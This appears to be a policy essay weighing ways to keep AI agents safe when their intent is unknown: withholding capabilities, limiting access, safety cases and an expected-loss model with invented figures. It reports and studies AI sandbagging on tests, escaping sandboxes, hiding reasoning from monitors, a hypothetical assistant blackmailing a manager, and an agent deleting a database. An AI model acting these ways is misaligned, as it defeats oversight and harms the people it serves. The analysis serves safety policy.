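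In cybersecurity the two are much harder to separate, because finding a flaw is the first step towards both fixing it and exploiting it. The skill also seems to come from general ability with code. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known flaws in Anthropic's test. Opus 5.5, a less specialised model, found 81.3% with its safeguards off. A developer that wanted a model without this skill might have to give up much of the model's programming ability.

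Withholding the skill would also deprive defenders of a great deal of help. According to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden vulnerabilities* (2026), some of the company's early partners reported at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. One analyst at the consulting firm Booz Allen used Mythos Preview to review eight working systems in twelve days, work that the firm estimates would otherwise have taken a larger team several months. Anthropic and its partners have an interest in reporting large numbers, and finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it. Still, losing even a fraction of this help would be serious.

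The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* cites a *TechCrunch* report that OpenAI spent $1.2 million on a search covering 948 possible flaws in the kernel of Linux, a widely used operating system. That is under $1,300 per possible flaw, a price that both a defender and a criminal with the same model could afford.

Defenders already complain about partial restrictions. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) found that many of them faced high refusal rates from the leading models. Some researchers told *TechCrunch* that the limits on Daybreak Blue leave them behind attackers who use downloadable models with the guardrails removed. In June, when Mythos-class models had reached only about 200 organisations, Chris Boehm of the security firm Zero Networks argued for wide release. He said that a capability in so few hands hardly helps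 the industry, whereas general access would let defenders work as fast as attackers.

Andrew Rubin of the security company Illumio draws the opposite lesson in Infosecurity Magazine's *New Fable 5 Is a "Mythos-Class" LLM Available to All, Anthropic Announces*. He calls the guardrails an admission that developers don't fully trust where the capability leads, and expects attackers to go after the capability itself. He is right that a classifier leaves the skill in the model, but it can still help, because an attacker who has to spend weeks getting past it is slower and easier to catch. Bengio and colleagues say that skilled attackers can consistently get round the safeguards on leading models, but that developers have greatly increased the effort this takes.

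Blackmail fails the first condition almost completely. To blackmail the manager, the assistant has to understand a letter, realise that she would hate others to see it, and write a conditional sentence. It needs the same abilities to summarise her mail and remind a customer about an unpaid bill. Even if a developer filtered every ransom note out of the training data, the model could still use these abilities to write one.

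The secret itself also arrives in the prompt, so no developer could have filtered the manager's letters out of the training data. Like the filtered models that were given an abstract, the assistant needs only to read and use what it has. To withhold anything here, the company has to restrict access to the letters. Choosing a model without hacking skill would help with only one of the threats considered earlier, the threat to read a mailbox that the company has locked.

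### Confirming that a capability is missing

A test can prove that a model has a skill, but a poor score may only mean that the tester prompted the model badly. The model may also have strategically underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging. Bengio and colleagues list evaluations that still work on models that sandbag among their research priorities.

If a model might hold back on tests, the case for withholding capabilities depends on the model's intent, which it was supposed to avoid. As an invented example, suppose a developer sees a 10% chance that unlearning has failed, and has a test that would expose the surviving capability 95% of the time if the model did its best. After a poor score, the chance that the capability is still there falls to about 0.6%. If the model might hold back, so that the test would expose the capability only half the time, the chance is still about 5%.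 The developer therefore has to decide how far to trust the model's effort before relying on a poor score.

The latest models make that judgment harder. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected a test, and Anthropic concedes that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. The company also ran them through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, down from 39% for Mythos 5. This test measures a model's tendency to escape rather than its ability to. The improvement may be real, but a model that suspects it is being tested also has a reason to stay in the sandbox.

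Retraining a model is a better test of whether it lacks dangerous knowledge than asking it questions. If the model has knowledge that its answers don't show, a short course of training on the subject should bring it out quickly, because training rewards right answers whatever the model was doing before. A model that still fails after 10,000 steps probably never had the knowledge. By this standard, *Deep Ignorance* provides good evidence that the knowledge is absent, while most claims about unlearning do not. But Bengio and colleagues report that developers seldom test downloadable models by retraining them on harmful material before release.

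Another advantage of filtering is that a developer can show others what it removed, though few have done so. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that several leading developers had mentioned filtering their data, but none had given precise details of what they removed or how they checked the result. An office that buys a model has to take the developer's word or rely on outside testers, whose access also depends on the developer. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, September 2026) reported that Anthropic had left the AI Security Institute out of pre-release testing for the first time. The institute did test version 5.2 before its release, as did METR and Frontier Design.

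### Keeping it missing

Anything that adds knowledge to a model can bring back a capability that its developer left out. The office might train the assistant on its own files, connect a search tool or switch to a newer version. Someone needs to check the model again after each change, but the people making the changes may not know that the developer left the capability out as a safeguard.

The problem is greatest with open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, so the developer can't limit access to selected users. Users can switch off external classifiers and retrain the model privately. The developer can't recall the copies, so a mistake at release is permanent. Only protections inside the weights go with the model, so training-data filtering and unlearning matter most here, but unfortunately unlearning is easy to reverse.

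Withholding a capability from one model also doesn't keep it out of others. According to Bengio and colleagues, open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the capability. If that range holds for hacking, an open-weight model as skilled as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted in April 2026, should appear between July 2026 and April 2027. The gap may be wider for hacking. Brad Medairy, who runs Booz Allen's cybersecurity business, says his firm's research shows that American models have a clear lead in finding flaws, though the firm also sells security services to the government.

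In its case for Daybreak, OpenAI accepts that restrictions do little more than delay attackers. It wants trusted defenders everywhere to have the strongest models before attackers can use AI on a large scale. How much this delay helps depends on how quickly defenders repair the flaws they find. The same delay would not help the manager, because models that anyone can download have for years been able to write a blackmail note.

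## Which choice is safer when intent is unknown

Governments faced a version of this choice long before there were AI agents, because they had to prepare against rivals whose plans they could not read. In 1958 the American political scientist J. David Singer, writing about the arms race with the Soviet Union, proposed a formula for how dangerous one country looks to another:

perceived threat = estimated capability × estimated intent.

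Singer multiplied estimated capability by estimated intent, so the threat disappears if either is zero. The United States doesn't fear Britain's nuclear missiles, and it would have little to fear from a hostile country without weapons. Singer also warned that governments tend to take a rival's weapons as evidence of hostile plans, so a higher estimate of capability raises the estimate of intent. People can make the same mistake with AI if they treat a model's skill at hacking as a sign that it intends to hack.

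*Deterrence and Perception*, an article on international politics, notes that people generally find it easier to judge what counts as harm than to estimate whether somebody will carry out a threat. The manager in the office example knows what she would lose if the assistant published her letters, but she has little idea whether it would try.

### An expected-loss model

Singer's "capability" combines skill and access, which an AI system can have separately. If we separate them and add the size of the loss and the price of the precautions, the formula becomes

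expected cost = *p* × *a* × *k* × *L* + *U*,

where

- *p* is the chance that the system has a harmful intent and acts on it;
- *a* is the chance that the safeguards on access fail;
- *k* is the chance that the system has the capability the harm requires;
- *L* is the size of the loss;
- *U* is the usefulness the company gives up for its safeguards.

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose the loss would be 10,000, measured in the same unit as lost usefulness. With no safeguards, *a* and *k* are both 1. Limiting access lets one attempt in five through (*a* = 0.2) and reduces usefulness by 10. Withholding fails to remove the capability one time in twenty (*k* = 0.05) and reduces usefulness by 30.

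| Option | Expected cost | *p* = 0.1% | *p* = 1% | *p* = 2% | *p* = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 10,000*p* | 10 | 100 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Limiting access | 2,000*p* + 10 | 12 | 30 | 50 | 210 |
| Withholding | 500*p* + 30 | 30.5 | 35 | 40 | 80 |
| Both, failing independently | 100*p* + 40 | 40.1 | 41 | 42 | 50 |
| Both, failing together | 500*p* + 40 | 40.5 | 45 | 50 | 90 |

If the two safeguards fail independently, the company's cheapest option depends on *p*. Using no safeguards is cheapest when *p* is below 0.00125 (1 in 800). Limiting access is cheapest from there to about 0.0133 (1 in 75), withholding the capability is cheapest from there to 0.025 (1 in 40), and doing both is cheapest above 0.025.

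Withholding alone is best only in a narrow range, which depends on the invented figures for lost usefulness. If withholding reduced usefulness by 60 instead of 30, it would never be the best choice by itself, and the company would go straight from limiting access to doing both.

The company only needs to know which range *p* falls in, not its exact value. Suppose *p* starts at 0.5%, where limiting access is the best choice. Under the invented rates used earlier, a threat the assistant writes in a situation that reads like a thriller doubles the odds of intent and raises *p* to about 1%, so limiting access is still best. The same threat during ordinary invoicing multiplies the odds by 40 and raises *p* to about 17%, which is high enough to justify both safeguards. If *p* started at 5%, the company would already want both, and neither threat would change its decision.

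The estimate also needs regular revision, because a new version of the model or a new tool could move the company from one range to another. Pistillo and colleagues recommend that the American government keep checking AI models in sensitive posts, as it does with staff who hold security clearances, rather than only when it buys them.

### Safeguards that fail together

The figure of 100*p* + 40 assumes that the two safeguards fail independently, so the chance that both fail is 0.2 × 0.05, or 1%. If instead the access controls fail every time the capability survives, the chance that both fail is 5%, the same as for withholding alone. The company then pays an extra 10 for access controls that don't reduce the risk, whatever *p* is.

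Most real cases fall somewhere in between. Let *r* be the chance that the access controls fail when the capability is still there. Using both safeguards then costs 500*rp* + 40, which is less than withholding alone when

*p* > 0.02 / (1 − *r*).

If *r* is 0.2, as it is when the failures are independent, the second safeguard is worth adding once *p* passes 2.5%. The threshold rises to 4% if *r* is 0.5, and to 20% if *r* is 0.9.

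For hacking, *r* is likely to be high, because a model that keeps this skill after a developer tries to remove it is also the kind most able to break out of a sandbox. The link is weaker for biology, because knowing how to grow a virus doesn't help a model get past a list of approved payees.

Safeguards can also fail together if they rely on the same evidence. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes four layers of protection, designed so that the others can prevent or limit harm if one fails. Monitoring works best when a model writes down what it intends to do. But Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* cites an Axios report that some advanced internal models have shown signs of concealing their reasoning or writing misleading explanations that satisfy human monitors. A model that did this could pass an alignment test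 and also evade the monitor if both relied on its written reasoning. The Axios report relies on unnamed sources, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens.

A company can lower *r* by making its safeguards differ. It could keep its backups with another supplier and have the bank enforce the list of payees, since the assistant can't reach the bank's software.

### Harm the model leaves out

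The company cannot reduce harm done by text alone by disconnecting tools, because the access term *a* stays at 1. If the text is a correct recipe for a poison, only withholding the capability helps. If it is a threat, *k* is also close to 1, so neither safeguard helps.

Suppose half of the 10,000 is harm like the manager's fright and whatever she does because of it. Neither safeguard reduces that half, so each saves half as much and all three thresholds double. The company would then pay for both only if it put *p* above 5%, instead of 2.5%. It might do better to spend the money on checking the assistant's messages before anyone reads them.

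Singer's formula also gives a threat of zero when intent is zero, which is reasonable for missiles but not for software that makes mistakes. An agent can delete a live database through confusion, as Replit's may have done, or because an outsider planted an instruction. If *e* is the chance of harm without intent, the company should use *p* + *e* in place of *p*. Limiting access is worthwhile once *e* alone exceeds 1 in 800, even if the company is sure that the assistant means no harm. Access controls will probably also work better against mistakes than against deliberate attempts, because a confused agent is less likely to look for a way around them.

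### Expected value, worst cases and precaution

The table compares averages, so it is of limited use to people who disagree widely about *p*. One alternative is to ignore probabilities and choose the option with the least bad worst outcome. Any safeguard can fail, so the worst outcome is always the full loss plus the price of the safeguards, which is 10,000 with none and 10,040 with both. A company that applied this rule strictly would therefore, strangely, either use the assistant without safeguards or not use it at all. If doing without the assistant would cost 200, the company would do without it however small *p* was.

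A more useful version assumes the worst only about intent. The company sets *p* to 1 but keeps its estimates of how often each safeguard fails. Using no safeguard then costs 10,000, limiting access 2,010, withholding 530, and doing both 140 if the safeguards fail independently or 540 if they fail together. Doing without the assistant still costs 200, so the company should use it with both safeguards if they fail independently, and should not use it if they fail together. The company no longer has to guess the assistant's intent, but it does have to know how its safeguards depend on each other. It also pays for protection it may not need. If the true *p* is 0.1%, using both safeguards costs about 40, while using none costs 10.

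Precautionary rules come in weak and strong forms. A weak one, from the United Nations' 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, is that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. That rule supports limiting access in the example, because doing so has only minor drawbacks and the loss could be permanent.

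Strong forms of precaution put the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman want companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards when their models are about to pass a set level of capability. A milder version is already common. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve companies with written protocols for keeping their models' risks acceptable.

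Strong precaution alone can't settle the choice when both options could do irreversible damage, because someone still has to estimate which harm is more likely. If a developer doesn't publicly release a model that finds software flaws, a hospital may remain vulnerable to an attack it could have prevented. If the developer does release the model, an attacker may use it against the same hospital.

### The value of waiting

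The expected-loss model treats reversible and irreversible choices alike. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher corrected for this in a 1974 paper about whether to build on a wild area. They showed that when a step is irreversible and the decision-maker expects to learn more, a simple comparison of expected costs and benefits overstates the value of acting now, even for someone who doesn't mind risk.

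Suppose a developer is deciding whether to publish a model's weights, which it can never recall. Publishing has a value of 100 if the model turns out to be harmless and −900 if it turns out to be harmful, and the developer sees a 5% chance that it is harmful. The expected value of publishing now is 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 900 = 50, which is better than never publishing. If the developer could instead wait three months, the benefit would fall to 80, but it would find out for certain whether the model is harmless. It would then publish only a harmless model, so waiting has a higher expected value of 0.95 × 80 = 76.

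The gain comes entirely from what the developer learns. If the model recognises the tests and behaves well in them regardless, three months of testing reveals nothing. The developer then publishes anyway and expects 0.95 × 80 − 0.05 × 900 = 31, which is less than if it had published at once. (These figures are invented too.)

This reasoning favours limiting access over most other measures when intent is unclear. An office can disconnect a payment tool today and reconnect it next month. It also learns more from watching the assistant work with few permissions than from leaving it switched off. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an example from limited internal use of a model built for long tasks. The company saw failures that its earlier tests had missed, so it paused access, built new tests from those failures, added monitoring of whole sequences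 of actions, and then restored limited access.

But waiting can be expensive. In August 2026, OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold while it collected evidence from smaller ones. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that tighter security caused significant costs and delays to the company's research, and that monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

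Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) that slowing AI's self-improvement across the industry from extremely fast to somewhat fast would give up little strategic advantage and might greatly improve safety. That is plausible if every leading developer slows down. A developer that waits alone takes on all of the disadvantage and may learn only that a rival has gone ahead. The article lists competition at home and abroad, the profit motive and President Trump's opposition among the obstacles to a joint slowdown.

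### Unable, contained or trusted

Whatever rule a company uses, someone has to justify the numbers it relies on. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends safety cases, which aviation and nuclear power already use. A safety case is a report that makes a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. A case for an assistant that sorts invoices therefore doesn't cover the same assistant once it can pay them.

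Anthropic has published sketches of safety cases. It would like a safety case to establish an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe, but it thinks a mathematical guarantee of safety in the real world is probably infeasible.

Clymer and colleagues sort the possible arguments into four categories in *Safety Cases* (2024). Three of them correspond to terms in the expected-loss model.

| Argument | What the developer claims | Term it keeps small | What could defeat it |
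|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | The system can't cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting | *k* | Tests that underestimate its skill |
| Control | The system can't cause one given the control measures | *a* | A gap the testers didn't find |
| Trustworthiness | The system behaves well although it could do great harm | *p* | Good behaviour that appears only in tests |
| Deference | Credible AI advisers judge the system safe | None directly | Advisers that are wrong or untrustworthy themselves |

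Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move down this list as their systems become more powerful. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) explains why, for systems that might manipulate people. Inability and control arguments both work only while the system's abilities stay below some threshold. A control argument, for example, relies on testers who play the part of the system, so it holds only if the real system can't manipulate people better than they can. Once the system is about as good as human experts, it is hard to defend the claim that its abilities are below the threshold, and the developer has to argue that the system could manipulate people but won't.

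AI systems may already have reached that point in persuasion, since they have outperformed champion debaters. A company could still argue that its assistant can't move money, because a payment limit doesn't get weaker as the assistant becomes more persuasive. That argument fails only if the assistant can persuade someone who can raise the limit.

### OpenAI's proposal of September 2026

Safety cases usually support a decision to put a system into use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, would require structured safety documentation earlier, before a developer continues any reinforcement learning run on its most advanced models. The July breach had shown that a model can do damage outside the company while still in development. OpenAI describes full safety cases as a goal, and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those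 for aircraft or nuclear plants, because new levels of capability bring unexpected complications.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists three pillars: alignment training, containment and monitoring. For alignment training, developers would remove faulty tasks that reward cheating and track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and they would have to stop if that reached a set level. For containment, they would attack their own sandboxes using partly trained versions of the model. They would also store agents' transcripts so that nobody can edit them, and automatically pause a run if nobody responded to an urgent monitoring alert.

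According to 卜's article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, on a Chinese financial news site, the proposal would also have a colleague from outside the training team look for flaws in the safety case and write a dissenting report, which the team would have to answer. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, would then review the case, and any one of them could stop the run. The company would also have a plan ready for pausing every run that relied on the case if someone later found a flaw that undermined it.

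A single-veto rule makes sense when a wrong approval does much more harm than a wrong refusal. But everyone who holds a veto works for OpenAI and has a stake in its next model. The proposal helps by giving auditors enough access to check the case, but it doesn't let them stop a run. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi doubts the measures would be enough but thinks full adoption would be a huge improvement on current practice.

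None of the three pillars limits what the model can do, which makes sense for a plan to train more capable models. In the expected-loss model, OpenAI was relying on *a* and *p*. InfoCom reports that Altman and Brockman later proposed limiting capability itself, through shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Developers could raise these limits as trust in safety methods grows. Altman and Brockman suggest basing the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A developer could therefore stay within such a limit while its model became much better at hacking. The proposal also doesn't settle how to enforce the limits.

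### Limiting access or withholding the capability

One argument for limiting access while keeping the benefits is that a company can do it now, without the developer's help, and reverse it later. In the worked example, limiting access removes 80% of the expected loss at a third of the cost of withholding. It also protects against mistakes and outside attackers.

The main reply is that boundaries fail, and fail more often as models improve. OpenAI concluded from the Hugging Face breach that nobody should rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. If a more skilful model in the example gets through the access controls half the time instead of a fifth of the time, the expected loss from limiting access becomes 5,000*p* + 10. Withholding is then the better choice once *p* passes about 0.4%, down from 1.3%.

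For the same reason, some employees of Anthropic and OpenAI have questioned whether their companies' most advanced internal models will be safe to release, Business Standard reports, again citing Axios. Some would restrict access to these models, and others ask whether to train more capable ones at all before safety methods improve. A misconfigured network or a tired reviewer's approval can't expose a capability that the model doesn't have.

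That argument is convincing for rare and catastrophic skills but not for ordinary ones, where *k* stays near 1 and the company gives up usefulness for nothing. A developer that withholds a model from the public must still limit what the model can access inside the laboratory, and OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access.

### Avoiding autonomous agents

Mitchell and colleagues would avoid the problem by not building fully autonomous agents. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), they argue that the risks to people grow as users hand over more control, but they accept systems in which a person keeps some control. The office could follow their advice by letting the assistant match invoices and draft replies while a clerk sends the replies and makes the payments.

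The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues went further in 2025, proposing a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict the world but have no goals of its own. It would form theories about its data, answer questions and state how uncertain it was. It could also guard an ordinary agent by estimating the chance that a proposed action would do harm, so that software could block the action if the chance was too high. If the design worked, *p* would be close to zero by design, and nobody would have to infer the system's intent from its behaviour.

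A system that only answers questions can still affect people through its answers, as the earlier work on oracles found. It is also easy to turn into an agent. A customer could ask it which action is most likely to get the invoices paid, have software carry out that action, and repeat. Bengio's proposal therefore depends on controls over how people use the system as well as on its design.

Another objection to withholding the ability to act is that the company gives up much of the 200 that the assistant was worth in the example, while a competitor may not. This objection is weak where a mistake could kill people, because that harm far outweighs any saving in clerks' time. It is stronger for routine invoices, where a payment ceiling already keeps the possible loss small.

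### Relying on good dispositions

One argument for relying on a system's dispositions is that the alternatives may become harder to verify. If models keep improving, developers will find it harder to show that a system can't do harm or that their controls would hold, which leaves only its intent. Good dispositions also prevent harm that other safeguards miss. An assistant with no tendency to threaten people won't frighten the manager, even when it has a chat window and all her letters. It could also take on jobs that can't be divided into safe pieces, such as handling her mail while she is on holiday.

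It is hard to prove that *p* is low enough. In the worked example, a company could do without other safeguards only if *p* were below 1 in 800. If a tester sees no misconduct in *n* independent trials, the true rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, so it would take about 2,400 clean trials to support a figure of 1 in 800. A developer can easily run that many, but the trials support the figure only if the model behaves the same way in real use.

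Altman and Brockman raise a different objection, arguing that even a fully aligned system could slip out of human control if its abilities far exceeded what people can understand. People could no longer tell whether it was still doing what they wanted, and would have to rely on what it told them. Business Standard reports a related dispute, in which rival AI leaders have criticised Anthropic's position on how much decision-making authority people should eventually delegate to AI.

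During training, when OpenAI is least sure of a model's alignment, it currently relies mainly on sandboxes and monitoring. It relies more on alignment later, when the model has passed its reviews and gets wider access. This order is sound as long as the earlier stages produce evidence about the model's intent.

### Restricting little

Some people think restrictions are the greater danger. Tang Jie, founder of the Chinese AI company Zhipu, argues that security comes from broad access rather than technological barriers, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. Broad access would help defenders and stop any one company or government from keeping the advantage to itself.

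The worry about power became concrete in June 2026, when the American government revoked public access to Anthropic's Fable model over security fears. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* says that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 also appeared to be going to only a small set of American companies, at the government's request. The essay describes the result as a licensing system whose requirements nobody knew, including the officials who ran it. Without a standard to meet, a developer that asked for permission could expect only a refusal. The essay still says that the catastrophic risks are serious and that the government should act on them.

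In the expected-loss model, this objection means that *U* is too small. The company counts only its own lost usefulness, but withholding a model also hurts hospitals, small firms and researchers who had no say in the decision. If the full loss from withholding were 300 instead of 30, limited access would remain the better choice until *p* reached about 16%.

But broad access also helps attackers, and concern about concentrated power is partly an argument for better rules. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body that would test the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Independent experts would hold a majority on its board, and open-source developers would have seats. Critics replied that the plan might leave the government in control. Amodei prefers a federal agency with legal power to block unsafe models. That would give the government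 more authority, but could also make it answer to courts and legislators.

The objection is much weaker against the limits a company places on its own assistant. When the company removes the assistant's permission to delete the finance folder, no defender loses a tool and nobody gains power over the public. People who want strong models available to everyone can therefore support strict permissions for each agent.
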